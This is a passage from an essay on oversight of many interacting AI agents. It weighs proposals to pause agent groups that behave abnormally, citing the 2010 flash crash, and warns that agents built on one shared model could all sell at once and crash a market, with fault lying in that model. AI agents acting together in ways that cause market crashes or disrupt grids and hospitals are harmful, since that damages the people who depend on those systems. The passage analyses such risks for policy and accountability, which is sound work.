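Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require pauses when a group of agents behaves abnormally, and cite the halt in trading during the flash crash as a model. They also suggest returning agents to earlier strategies and limiting how many can interact at once. But the E-mini traded on a single exchange, while agents that deal with each other across many websites have no central point where they could be paused. A pause could also do damage if the agents were running a power grid or ordering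 a hospital's supplies.

Shared AI models could do the most to change how blame is assigned. In 2010, rival firms wrote their own programs, and any similarity between the programs was mostly unintended. Hammond and colleagues warn that a few AI models may soon make the decisions for a vast number of agents that look independent. If those agents all respond to a falling price by selling, the market can crash even though each owner controls only a tiny part of the selling.

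Such a crash would look like a system accident from the outside, because no single owner's agent could have caused it alone and removing any one of them would change nothing. Yet the fault could lie in a single component, the shared model. Wang and Saxena's simulation gives this some support, since agents based on one model made a large crash much deeper and agents based on another did not. An investigator who looked only at the owners might conclude that nobody was responsible, even though the model's developer could have discovered in tests that the model tended to sell and corrected this for all the agents at once.
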